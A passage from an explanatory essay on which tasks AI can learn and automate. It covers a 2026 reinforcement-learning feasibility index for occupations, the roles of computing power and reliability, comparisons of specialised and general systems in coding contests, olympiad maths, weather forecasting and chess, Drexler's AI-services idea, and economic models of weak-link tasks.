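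Brynjolfsson and Mitchell limited their claims to the dominant methods of the time, chiefly supervised learning, and expected other methods to suit other tasks. So their list may have been right about supervised learning but become a poor guide within ten years.

In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) used an extended version of the criteria to score 964 American occupations. Online workers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements on a five-point scale. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9, and massage therapists lowest, at 2.78. Half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50, so the scores barely distinguish most jobs and yield few testable predictions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that the criteria would need updating as the technology changed.

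### An index from 2026

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, base their forecast on the newer method. They estimate how feasible it would be to use reinforcement learning to improve a language model at each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, first gives a score of zero to tasks that require a physical body, which excludes 43.9% of them. It then rates the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

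| Dimension | What a high score means | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A cheap digital copy of the setting is possible | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Each instance of the task is much like the last | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task has few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
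| Feedback | Feedback is frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task through text or commands | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | The result is something a grader can inspect by itself | 6.6 |

If S is the average of the eight ratings, the task's index is

(S − 1)/9 × 100.

An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks at about 75. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and laboratory technicians who prepare tissue samples.

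The index differs most from earlier forecasts for jobs that involve little text but have measurable results. A 2024 study estimated which tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on that measure but high on the index, because instruments quickly show whether a worker has done the right thing. Musicians and chief executives score high on the 2024 measure but low on the index.

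Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet tested the index against what firms actually automate. They repeated the rating with two other language models, and the new occupation scores correlated with the originals at about 0.97. The index is therefore consistent but not necessarily accurate, because all three models were given the same instructions. Those instructions stated that reinforcement learning is most effective on tasks with verifiable outcomes and settings that can be simulated. Because the index assumes the checkability explanation, it can't be used as evidence for it.

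Averaging the ratings also hides bottlenecks. A task that scored 10 on seven dimensions but 1 on verification would have an index of 87.5, higher than any occupation's, even though no one could reliably tell whether the model had done it well. If every dimension is essential, taking the lowest rating or multiplying the ratings would be a better measure.

A rough comparison with the worker study does not support the index. Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average index of any occupational group (56.1), and construction has the lowest (7.6). Yet workers accepted 55.6% of answers to computer and mathematical tasks and 68.4% of answers to construction tasks. This falls well short of refuting the index, because the construction tasks covered only paperwork, GPT-5 set the difficulty of each task to suit its occupation, and the index is meant to predict future improvement.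 A proper test would rank tasks by the index now and check in a few years whether models had improved most on the highest-ranked tasks.

### Why the factors are hard to separate

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also examined how the eight ratings vary together, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of measures that capture the most variation. Among the tasks that passed the physical gate, one combination captured 69.0% of the variation in the ratings, and all eight contributed to it positively. A second combination, consisting almost entirely of tool access, captured another 13.2%.

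A task that is easy to check also tends to be easy to simulate, short, and similar from one instance to the next. Data entry has all four of these advantages and running a company has none, so if AI learns data entry first, any of the four could be the reason.

More cases would help, but researchers need many of them. In an ordinary regression with two factors, the number of cases needed to estimate each effect with a given precision grows in proportion to

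1/(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the factors. At a correlation of 0.8, the study needs nearly three times as many cases as it would if the factors were unrelated. METR had nine benchmarks.

The 69% figure may exaggerate how closely the factors are correlated. One language model gave all eight ratings in a single answer, so a general judgment that a task was easy could have influenced all of them. The index also has no rating for how much data already exists, so it can't show how closely data availability is correlated with the other factors.

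Some domains have advanced quickly despite a weakness in one factor. In Go, exact simulation made up for the length of the games, and in protein structure prediction, an archive of known structures made up for how slowly predictions can be checked. These cases show that a particular strength can offset a particular weakness, but not how much of one factor is needed to offset a lack of another.

### Computing power and investment

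Chess and Go are a natural test of the three factors because they are almost identical on all of them, with complete rules, exact simulators and instant results. Yet a computer beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, and no program beat a top Go professional for about another twenty years. After each player's first move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power to beat Lee Sedol as IBM's Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov.

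They studied computing power and performance in five domains, and estimated how much better each gets with ten times the computing power.

| Domain | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasting | A third of a degree better, three days ahead |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to the real structure |
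| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

The gain for oil partly disappears each year because the easier wells run out. With computing power unchanged, BP's success rate falls by 14 percentage points a year, so BP would need to double its computing power every year to keep the rate steady.

Across the five domains, Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. In chess the figure was 88%, which they interpret as leaving only 12% for better algorithms and everything else. This interpretation overstates the contribution of hardware, because algorithms improved over the same decades as computing power and some of their effect is included in the 88%. They also cite research suggesting that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, several years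 before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer.

Computing power also can't by itself explain why some domains advance and others don't, because developers can buy it for any domain. To improve a system with it, they need a source of data or feedback, such as a simulator, a checker or a large dataset. More processors let AlphaGo play more games, but they don't make patients in a drug trial recover sooner. Computing power therefore explains much of the timing of progress in suitable domains, and the three factors help explain which domains are suitable.

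Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that their index identifies where reinforcement learning can be used, and that labour costs and capital investment determine when it will be. Building a practice environment costs the same whether the resulting AI replaces ten workers or a million, so companies have more reason to build one for a common, well-paid task. By that reasoning, some of the clerical jobs at the top of the index could be automated later than harder but better-paid work. Companies have already started paying for such environments. Start-ups build virtual workplaces with email, chat and a web browser, and Meta has begun recording its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents.

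Heavy investment may also have made recent progress in coding and maths unusually fast. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts growth in software time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power, because developers can't keep raising that share. If so, part of the measured speed comes from a one-off shift of resources. But developers also invest more where training already works, so high spending on coding may be a result of code being easy to check as well as a cause of progress.

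### Physical access and tolerance for error

The physical gate in the 2026 index separates tasks more sharply than any of its eight ratings. Physical work is hard largely because data are scarce and real attempts are slow, which the three factors already cover. But Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attributed robots' clumsiness mainly to their mechanical parts rather than to machine learning. A better training score doesn't make a robot's hand more sensitive, so hardware should count as a separate cause.

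Tolerance for error affects when people can rely on a system. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Epoch AI's Anson Ho asked why AI hadn't automated more work when models could already do one-hour software tasks half the time. He calculated that if a job requires 99% success, the feasible task length shrinks about 100-fold, from an hour to under a minute. On the office tasks, the best models reached 60% success on 90-minute tasks in early 2024, but Mertens and colleagues estimate that even by late 2025 they could achieve 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

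How soon a system becomes reliable enough to use depends on both the reliability its users need and how fast it improves. Suppose a system fails once an hour on average, and its users need it to fail only once in 1,000 hours. The average time between failures must double about ten times. This takes two and a half years if each doubling takes three months, but nearly 17 years if each takes 20 months. Systems in a domain like driving can therefore improve steadily for a decade while users see almost no change in what they can safely hand over.

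Besides reliability, Ho's explanation includes missing information. He looked through emails he had received and found that automating the replies would often require information no model had, such as what people had said in an earlier meeting or which opportunities he cared about. This is a special kind of data shortage, because a model trained on billions of emails may still lack a fact that a reply depends on.

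### How the choice of measure changes the apparent speed

Some measures have a ceiling, such as an exam score or the percentage of crashes a car prevents. Others, such as the length of task a system can do, can keep growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same improvement can look very different on the two kinds of measure.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single error causes it to fail, and each new system makes a tenth as many errors per step as the last.

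| Errors per step | Success on the 100-step task | Steps at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

Progress seems absent, then sudden, then nearly over on the bounded measure in the middle column, but on the unbounded measure in the last column, every system is ten times better than the one before. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so she gains less and less from better models. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and keeps benefiting.

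The same distinction changes how the chess results look. Elo ratings are logarithmic. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four. A program that starts level with its opponent would win 80% of games (ignoring draws) with ten times the computing power, 94% with a hundred times, and 98.5% with a thousand times. Measured by win rate, extra computing power soon adds very little. Thompson and colleagues, who use Elo, describe linear improvement from exponential growth in computing power. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if strength is measured by the odds of winning, the same data show a power law with no ceiling.

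The choice of measure also affects whether cheap systems catch up with expensive ones. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose budget is fixed, while both benefit from better chips and methods. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, but otherwise it generally persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the most powerful computers no longer have an advantage for anyone who only wants to beat people, although they still beat the smartphone.

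Doubling times can mislead even when every domain uses the same unbounded measure. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the length of office task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is at the fast end of METR's range. But their success on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate took more than two years to halve. The doubling time is short because the curve is so flat. If d is the yearly gain in log-odds and b is the slope for a tenfold increase in length, the feasible length grows each year by a factor of

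10^(d/b).

For the office tasks, the yearly gain d is about 0.36 and the slope b is 0.27, which gives 22-fold growth a year. With the slope of 1.08 from METR's data, the same gain produces only about twofold growth, and the doubling time rises from 2.7 months to nearly 11. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

METR's 2025 comparison may have the same problem wherever METR had to assume the slope. METR could check the assumption for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the real slope was much steeper than the assumed 0.6. Using 0.6 there made the horizons estimated from high scores too long and made progress look faster than it was.

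## When does a specialised system beat a general one?

Developers can build an AI system for one domain or adapt a general-purpose model to it. General-purpose models have overtaken specialised systems in programming contests and olympiad maths, while specialised systems have stayed ahead in weather forecasting and chess. The difference probably has more to do with the form of each domain's data and how much error the domain tolerates than with how hard the domain is.

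### The bitter lesson and its limits

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that make use of computing power are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. During a single research project, a team has a roughly fixed amount of computing, so the obvious way to get better results is to build in human knowledge of the domain. Over a decade or two, far more computing becomes available, and methods that can use it do better than those that rely on built-in knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to benefit from any amount of computing.

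In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton finds the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and the breakthrough eventually comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, for example, teams that programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to teams whose statistical methods used less of this knowledge and much more calculation.

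Brundage points out that Deep Blue's developers relied heavily on chess expertise, and that even AlphaGo's search used some hand-designed features.

"The Bitter Lesson" by Sutton favours general methods, which can still produce specialised systems. AlphaZero's method is general, but each program it produces plays one game. Sutton's argument implies that the best chess program will come from search and learning rather than from rules written by grandmasters. It doesn't imply that a chatbot should beat a chess program at chess.

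Rozanov and colleagues argue that Sutton's bitter lesson reaches a limit where results are slow to check. Sutton assumes that the scarce resource gets exponentially cheaper, as computing does, but the wait for a chemical reaction doesn't shrink in the same way.

They propose dividing the task into stages designed by experts, as they tried with GPU programs. A chemist similarly makes the precursors before combining them. Working in stages narrows the search, and it gives feedback sooner if the early stages are quicker to check than the finished product.

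Sutton accepts that expert knowledge helps in the short term, so he would expect its advantage to fade with more training data, as it did in that experiment. But where each measurement takes a month, collecting enough data for that to happen could take decades.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI systems, one using a hand-made strategy and the other a learned one, on the 2024 problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and get credit for each part of a problem (a subtask) that they solve.

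The first, o1-ioi, was the general reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming and a selection procedure that people designed for the contest.

1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and the system grouped together solutions that gave the same outputs.
3. The system ranked the groups using test results and a learned score, with weights tuned on earlier years' problems.
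4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

o1-ioi competed live, with the same ten hours as the human contestants, and scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the procedure was worth nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had often written a better program than the ones the procedure picked.

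The second system, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no elaborate procedure. OpenAI had it write about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computing to produce. It scored 395.64. During training, o3 had picked up some of the techniques that engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs.

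Results on the contest site Codeforces show the contribution of each step.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The hand-made procedure added three times as many points as the extra training. o3 then scored much higher without the procedure. The results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI tested o3 after the olympiad and had given it more training and more recent data. They show only that a stronger general model could do without the procedure.

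General models have continued to improve. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The same year, a group of OpenAI's general reasoning models solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the ICPC, the main university contest. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's model solved one problem that no university team solved.

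In July 2026, an OpenAI model beat 12 of the world's best programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. It had no internet access and only a little extra software to help it use more computing. In the division for exact solutions, it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that it also won the division for open-ended problems, where an OpenAI model had come second to a person a year earlier.

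A result from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) makes the case for general models less clear. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) further trained NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra on contest problems. During the olympiad, the resulting model scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The team kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the organisers didn't supervise the run, and it used up to 760 graphics chips.

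Much of that score came from repeated attempts. On the 2025 problems, an earlier contest-trained version scored 304 with one program per problem. It scored 502 when it could write up to 200 programs in each of five rounds, submit ten, and use the results to improve the next batch. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that a general model, gpt-oss-120b, reached gold standard on those problems with many attempts and a selection procedure.

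Scores for a single program per problem give a better idea of what the specialised training added.

| Model | Training | Share of points, IOI 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Contest | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Contest, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Contest, using GLM-5.2's solutions | 59.4% |
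| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |

Contest training more than doubled the small model's score, raising it above that of the general version of Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many parameters for each token. The training helped Ultra much less. Even after learning from solutions by the general model GLM-5.2, Ultra did worse than GLM-5.2. Ficek and colleagues don't report how GLM-5.2 does with the same five rounds of feedback, so their result doesn't show that a specialised model would beat it in a contest.

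### Olympiad mathematics

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained it. Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. It then practised proving or disproving formal problems, which took as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips provide in 20 days.

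For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test on many variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, until it could prove the original. Adapting to a single problem is about as specialised as a system can get.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. But experts had to translate the problems by hand into Lean, a formal language for writing proofs. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

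| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Problems translated into formal language; up to three days for a problem |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Ordinary language; within the contestants' time limit |
| 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning model | 35 | Solved the same five problems as Gemini |
| 2026 | Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 each | Received the problems after the contestants had finished; had a deadline |

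Maginative (2025) gives the conditions for Gemini. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describes it as a custom research model, so it was not quite an ordinary product. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports the 2026 scores from the companies' own announcements. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers marked its answers. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

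The investor Deedy Das said that four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, scored a perfect 42 when he tried them on the 2026 problems. His test was informal, but it suggests that perfect scores no longer depend on one company's special effort.

The problems change every year, so these scores aren't strictly comparable, but easier questions can't explain a rise from 28 to 42 in two years, with much less time per problem by 2025. AlphaProof keeps one advantage, because Lean guarantees that its proofs are correct, while a proof in ordinary language still needs someone to check it.

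AlphaProof used search and learning on an enormous scale, as Sutton recommends, so it wasn't a usual case of the bitter lesson. Its disadvantage was that general-purpose models could learn from a much broader range of material.

### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, specialised learning systems compete mainly with physics simulations. A simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses physical laws to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them.

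The learning systems rely on reanalysis archives. Meteorologists make these archives by combining decades of measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites with a physics model that fills in the gaps. The result is a complete record of the atmosphere over time. One of the most widely used, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of ERA5. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It uses each prediction to make the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. It was more accurate than ECMWF's leading physics forecast on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead that its developers tested. A forecast took under a minute on one AI chip, whereas the physics model needed a supercomputer.

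Weather agencies have since put similar systems into daily use. ECMWF launched AIFS in February 2025. ECMWF reported that it improved on its physics model by up to 20% on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, while using about a thousandth of the energy. The American agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a system based on GraphCast, which predicted the paths of cyclones better than NOAA's physics model but predicted their strength less well. NOAA also found that a mixed set of AI and physics forecasts did better than either kind alone.

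Both agencies kept their physics models, which also help produce the starting state that the learning systems need. Another reason to keep them is that a system trained to minimise average squared error tends to smooth out extremes, because predicting a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place gives a larger error than predicting a blurred one.

GraphCast supports both sides of the argument about expert knowledge. It has almost no physics built in, but it learned from an archive created partly with physicists' equations.

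### Chess

Stockfish, the leading chess program, can examine millions of positions a second and judges them with a small neural network. Its developers originally wrote the rules for judging positions by hand. They added the network in 2020 and later removed the handwritten rules, much as Sutton would have predicted. Chess program rating lists put Stockfish above 3,600, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882.

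General-purpose models were far weaker than chess programs in August 2025, when Google's data science platform Kaggle held a public chess tournament for eight of them. OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the final and estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. A rating 2,400 points below Stockfish's would imply that o3 scores about one point in a million games against it, although ratings from different groups of players aren't strictly comparable. Newer models may be much stronger, but even one as good as Carlsen would lose to a chess program on a phone.

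Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can play chess well. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers trained one on 10 million games, using the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of the possible moves. The model could only play chess, had just 270 million parameters and didn't search ahead, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

### Why the results differ

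Contest problems, programs and proofs are all text, so a general-purpose model can apply what it has learned from a vast amount of other text. AlphaProof could use much less text, because people have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary language. Lean's library also lacked much of what olympiad geometry requires, so Google DeepMind needed a second system for it. AlphaProof eventually solved 75.7% of past olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

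Weather data are very different from text. One of GraphCast's snapshots of the atmosphere contains about 235 million numbers, which would take hundreds of millions of tokens to write out, and very little that a model learns from books would help it calculate the next snapshot. Broad training therefore helps much less with weather forecasting, and a specialised data archive matters more, as it did for AlphaFold.

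Specialised systems often need less computing to run. The contest-trained Nemotron-3-Nano did slightly better than the general version of Ultra with a fraction of the computing per token, and GraphCast uses far less computing than a physics simulation. AlphaProof is an exception. A thousandfold increase in its computing per problem, from 12 chip-hours to 500 chip-days, raised its success rate on past olympiad problems only from 43.7% to 58.3%. Its training was also so expensive that Hubert and colleagues doubt most academic groups could repeat it. A general-purpose model costs even more to train, but its developer can spread that cost over many uses.

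The domains also differ in the precision they require. In a programming contest, only the best submissions count, so a model can fail most of the time and still win. In chess, a player can't take back a bad move. Someone who blunders on 1% of moves will make at least one blunder in a third of 40-move games, and a strong program will nearly always exploit it. Weather forecasts have a similar problem, since an error in the first six-hour step carries over into the other 39.

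Four domains are too few to test this explanation properly, but if it is right, general-purpose models should next overtake specialised systems in text-based work that allows many attempts. Specialised systems should last longest where the data are large sets of measurements, or where a system must make thousands of accurate decisions in a row using little compute for each.

### General models that use specialised tools

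Many of the best results come from combining specialised and general systems. Even AlphaProof needed a general-purpose model for the three problems it solved in 2024, because each required finding an answer before proving it. Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before proving the right ones.

General-purpose models can also build the tools themselves. In the last round of the 2026 IOI run, Ficek and colleagues had their model write test generators and a scoring program. The system used these to choose ten submissions per problem from 1,000 candidates. The language models in AlphaEvolve similarly write search programs.

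Asking what would still work without the general-purpose model helps to decide whether such a result counts as narrow progress. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres can run without a language model, so it is a narrow system that a general one helped to build. The slow checking program that o3 writes is useful for only one problem, and the ability to write another lies in o3, so that is general progress. A chatbot that calls Stockfish can play superhuman chess, but all the chess ability is in Stockfish.

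AlphaProof's olympiad result is mostly narrow by this test, because a person could have suggested the answers instead of Gemini, but Gemini 1.5 Pro could not have produced AlphaProof's proofs.

As general-purpose models get better at programming, they should make specialised systems cheaper to build, so progress in narrow AI will depend partly on progress in general AI. But specialised systems will still need training data. Even if a general-purpose model could write all of GraphCast's code, training GraphCast would still require an archive like ERA5.

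## How much could AI automate without general intelligence?

AI could automate a great deal without any single system that can do everything a person can. Developers could build a separate system for each task, as they have for weather forecasting, or use one general-purpose model in many limited roles. The main difficulties are combining these systems and automating the remaining tasks.

### Many services instead of one agent

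*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large enough collection of AI services could do everything a general agent would. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, and stops when it has finished. Complex services combine simpler ones, and some services coordinate others. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in his name for the idea, Comprehensive AI Services.

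No collection covers every task at the start, so the argument depends on services that build new services.

1. As AI advances, it takes over human tasks one by one.
2. Developing AI consists of human tasks, such as interpreting what a client wants, suggesting designs, testing systems and monitoring them in use.
3. AI will therefore gradually take over the development of AI, including new services on request.
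4. Anyone who needs something new can then order a service for it, so a general agent that improves itself would add little.

The AI services Drexler describes can have broad knowledge even if each does a narrow task. He thinks a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, although it only translates text. So he argues that nobody needs a general agent, which is a weaker claim than that narrow systems are enough.

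In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that does nearly all of them. But he doubts that a collection of services can compete with a unified system for long, because some tasks are hard to divide. While writing his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, which take less work to build once than many times.

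Ngo's third objection is that an overseer that chooses and combines services for any new task would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, which sounds a lot like general intelligence. He expects Drexler to answer that the overseer could itself be a set of bounded services. In that case, they disagree only about how well an overseer divided this way would perform.

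The record since 2019 partly supports both Ngo and Drexler. General-purpose models have overtaken specialised systems in much text-based work, as one would expect from Ngo's point about shared abilities. But developers often use these models for bounded jobs and connect them to specialised tools, which resembles Drexler's picture.

People could also do the overseeing themselves. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as E decisions. A person has to specify the ones that the AI can't guess, check its work, correct its errors and divide the task into parts. Human effort is then

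H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where ν is the share of decisions that the AI can't guess, and the other terms are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and a person spends one unit of effort specifying each novel decision. With a weaker AI system, every 1,000 decisions require about 840 units of human effort. With a system that makes fewer mistakes and catches most of them itself, they require about 360. Even a system that made no mistakes and needed no checking would require 300, because a person would still have to specify the novel decisions. Better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but the total still doubles when a project doubles in size.

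Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Automatic tests can remove most of the checking, and one high-level instruction may settle many smaller decisions. If an AI system learned what its user wanted while working, the effort of specifying a task could grow much more slowly than the task itself.

### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the overall gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

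He then argued that even this could be too high, because the early evidence came from easy-to-learn tasks. According to MIT Sloan, these tasks have a direct link between action and outcome, and success is easy to measure. In hard-to-learn tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from.

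Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 5% of the economy and saves 14% on each, for a gain of 0.7%. If half of those tasks are hard and AI saves only 4% on them, the gain falls to 0.45%.

Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Later evidence also suggests that the set of hard tasks can change. Training with rubrics has improved a model's answers to open-ended medical questions, and in the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers accepted a larger share of answers to healthcare practitioners' tasks than to computing tasks. These results show that developers can train AI on some hard tasks, at least written ones, but they don't show that this saves as much money as automating Acemoglu's easy tasks.

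### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*) give another reason why an estimate based on early savings could be too low. A firm automates a task once machines cost no more than people, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

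The same model puts a limit on what partial automation can achieve. Suppose a product requires two tasks, done in amounts a and b, and output is

1 / (1/a + 1/b).

If a and b are both 2, output is 1. If a machine does an unlimited amount of the first task, output rises only to 2, and only more of the second task can raise it further. Jones and Tonetti call tasks like the second one weak links.

More generally, if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

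(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is 0.5 in the two-task example. The formula applies only when σ is below 1, because at 1 or above, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited.

| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
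| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times current output | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Tasks worth 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, partly because studies usually find that capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other. They also point out that since 2000, computing power has grown enormously, but the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We would expect this if cheap computing can't replace the other things a business needs.

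The results in the table depend heavily on σ. The gain in output from cognitive work is 19% when σ is 0.3, but output more than triples when σ is 0.75. The figures also assume that the amount of other work stays the same. If people who lost office jobs became nurses or builders, they would add to this scarce work and output would rise further.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, when automation speeds up research, growth accelerates because new ideas lead to more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

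These results are preliminary, and one of the main inputs is weak. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to measure how many tasks each industry had automated over the decades. Their central estimate is that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation were half the rate from Deep Research, this minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

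### How the remaining tasks could supply their own data

Weak-link tasks limit output only while people still do them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) asks whether machines would eventually take over these tasks too, using a model of the feedback loop between automation and the data that work produces.

1. Doing a task produces data about it, whether a person or a machine does the work.
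2. More data make machines better at the task, with diminishing returns. Machine productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of useful data and η is between 0 and 1.
3. Whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, does the task.
4. The resulting output adds to the data, and the loop repeats.

If data from one task are useless for every other, machines take over all tasks in the long run when

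σ ≤ 1/η.

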